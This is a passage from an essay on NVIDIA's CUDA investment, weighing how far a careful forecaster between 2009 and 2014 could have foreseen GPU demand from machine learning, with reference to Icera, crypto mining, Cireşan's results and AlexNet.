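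The argument is weak because it can justify almost anything. Nobody in 2007 could have defended the 5 percent or the $20 billion, and assuming a bigger payoff would justify a bigger budget. NVIDIA's case for mobile chips looked far more solid, because Huang could base it on the number of phones. In 2011 the company paid $352 million in cash for the modem maker Icera, according to NVIDIA's *2012 Annual Review* (2012). That was more than Tesla had earned in any year. The bet failed, as did Intel's Larrabee and IBM's Cell, which, like CUDA, were attempts to open a market for parallel chips. Looking only at CUDA makes the odds seem easier to judge than they were.

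Still, CUDA was a better bet than most because it did not depend on any particular use. The Chip Letter's *Sustaining Nvidia's Long Game* notes that Huang could not have known that AI or cryptocurrency would matter so much, and sums up a common view that he deserves admiration for "creating his own luck, but it was still luck". The cryptocurrency boom is useful evidence because it was also unexpected. Peddie estimated that it had accounted for $1.05 billion in graphics card sales by the end of 2017. Miners also bought AMD's cards, so mining required a fast programmable chip but not the courses and libraries NVIDIA had spent years building.

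### What could a careful forecaster have known?

In 2009, a forecaster who read machine learning papers could have known that training a neural network was mostly matrix multiplication, and that a gaming card did it more than ten times faster than a good CPU program. But she had no way of knowing that larger networks would beat the methods then in fashion. There was also no spending to measure. Ng recalled in the Sequoia podcast that a student, Ian Goodfellow, had helped him build his group's first GPU server in a dorm room. The honest approach would have been to add a line to NVIDIA's market estimate for uses without a budget, naming machine learning as a leading candidate but giving no dollar amount.

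**In 2011**, she would have known one important new fact, that Cireşan's group had set records with plain networks, mainly by making them bigger and training them longer on GPUs. If accuracy kept rising with the amount of computing, customers would always want more chips. The records were only for handwritten digits and small pictures, but she would have had good reason to take machine vision more seriously than NVIDIA did, though NVIDIA was already calling it an emerging application. She would probably still have ranked phones first, as Huang did, since people were buying hundreds of millions of them.

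By the end of 2013, the evidence was much stronger. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest by eleven percentage points, and "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper describing it, predicted that faster GPUs and more data would improve the result. Google had used 1,000 machines on a similar problem, so at least one very rich company wanted this kind of computing. A careful forecaster could have said that web companies might soon buy more GPUs than laboratories did. In April 2014 Huang said that machine learning might need millions of GPUs, worth perhaps $3 billion, and the evidence at the time would not have supported a much larger forecast. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue reached $3 billion in FY2020. Six years later it was more than 60 times as large, largely because of chatbots built on the Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers did not publish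 until 2017.
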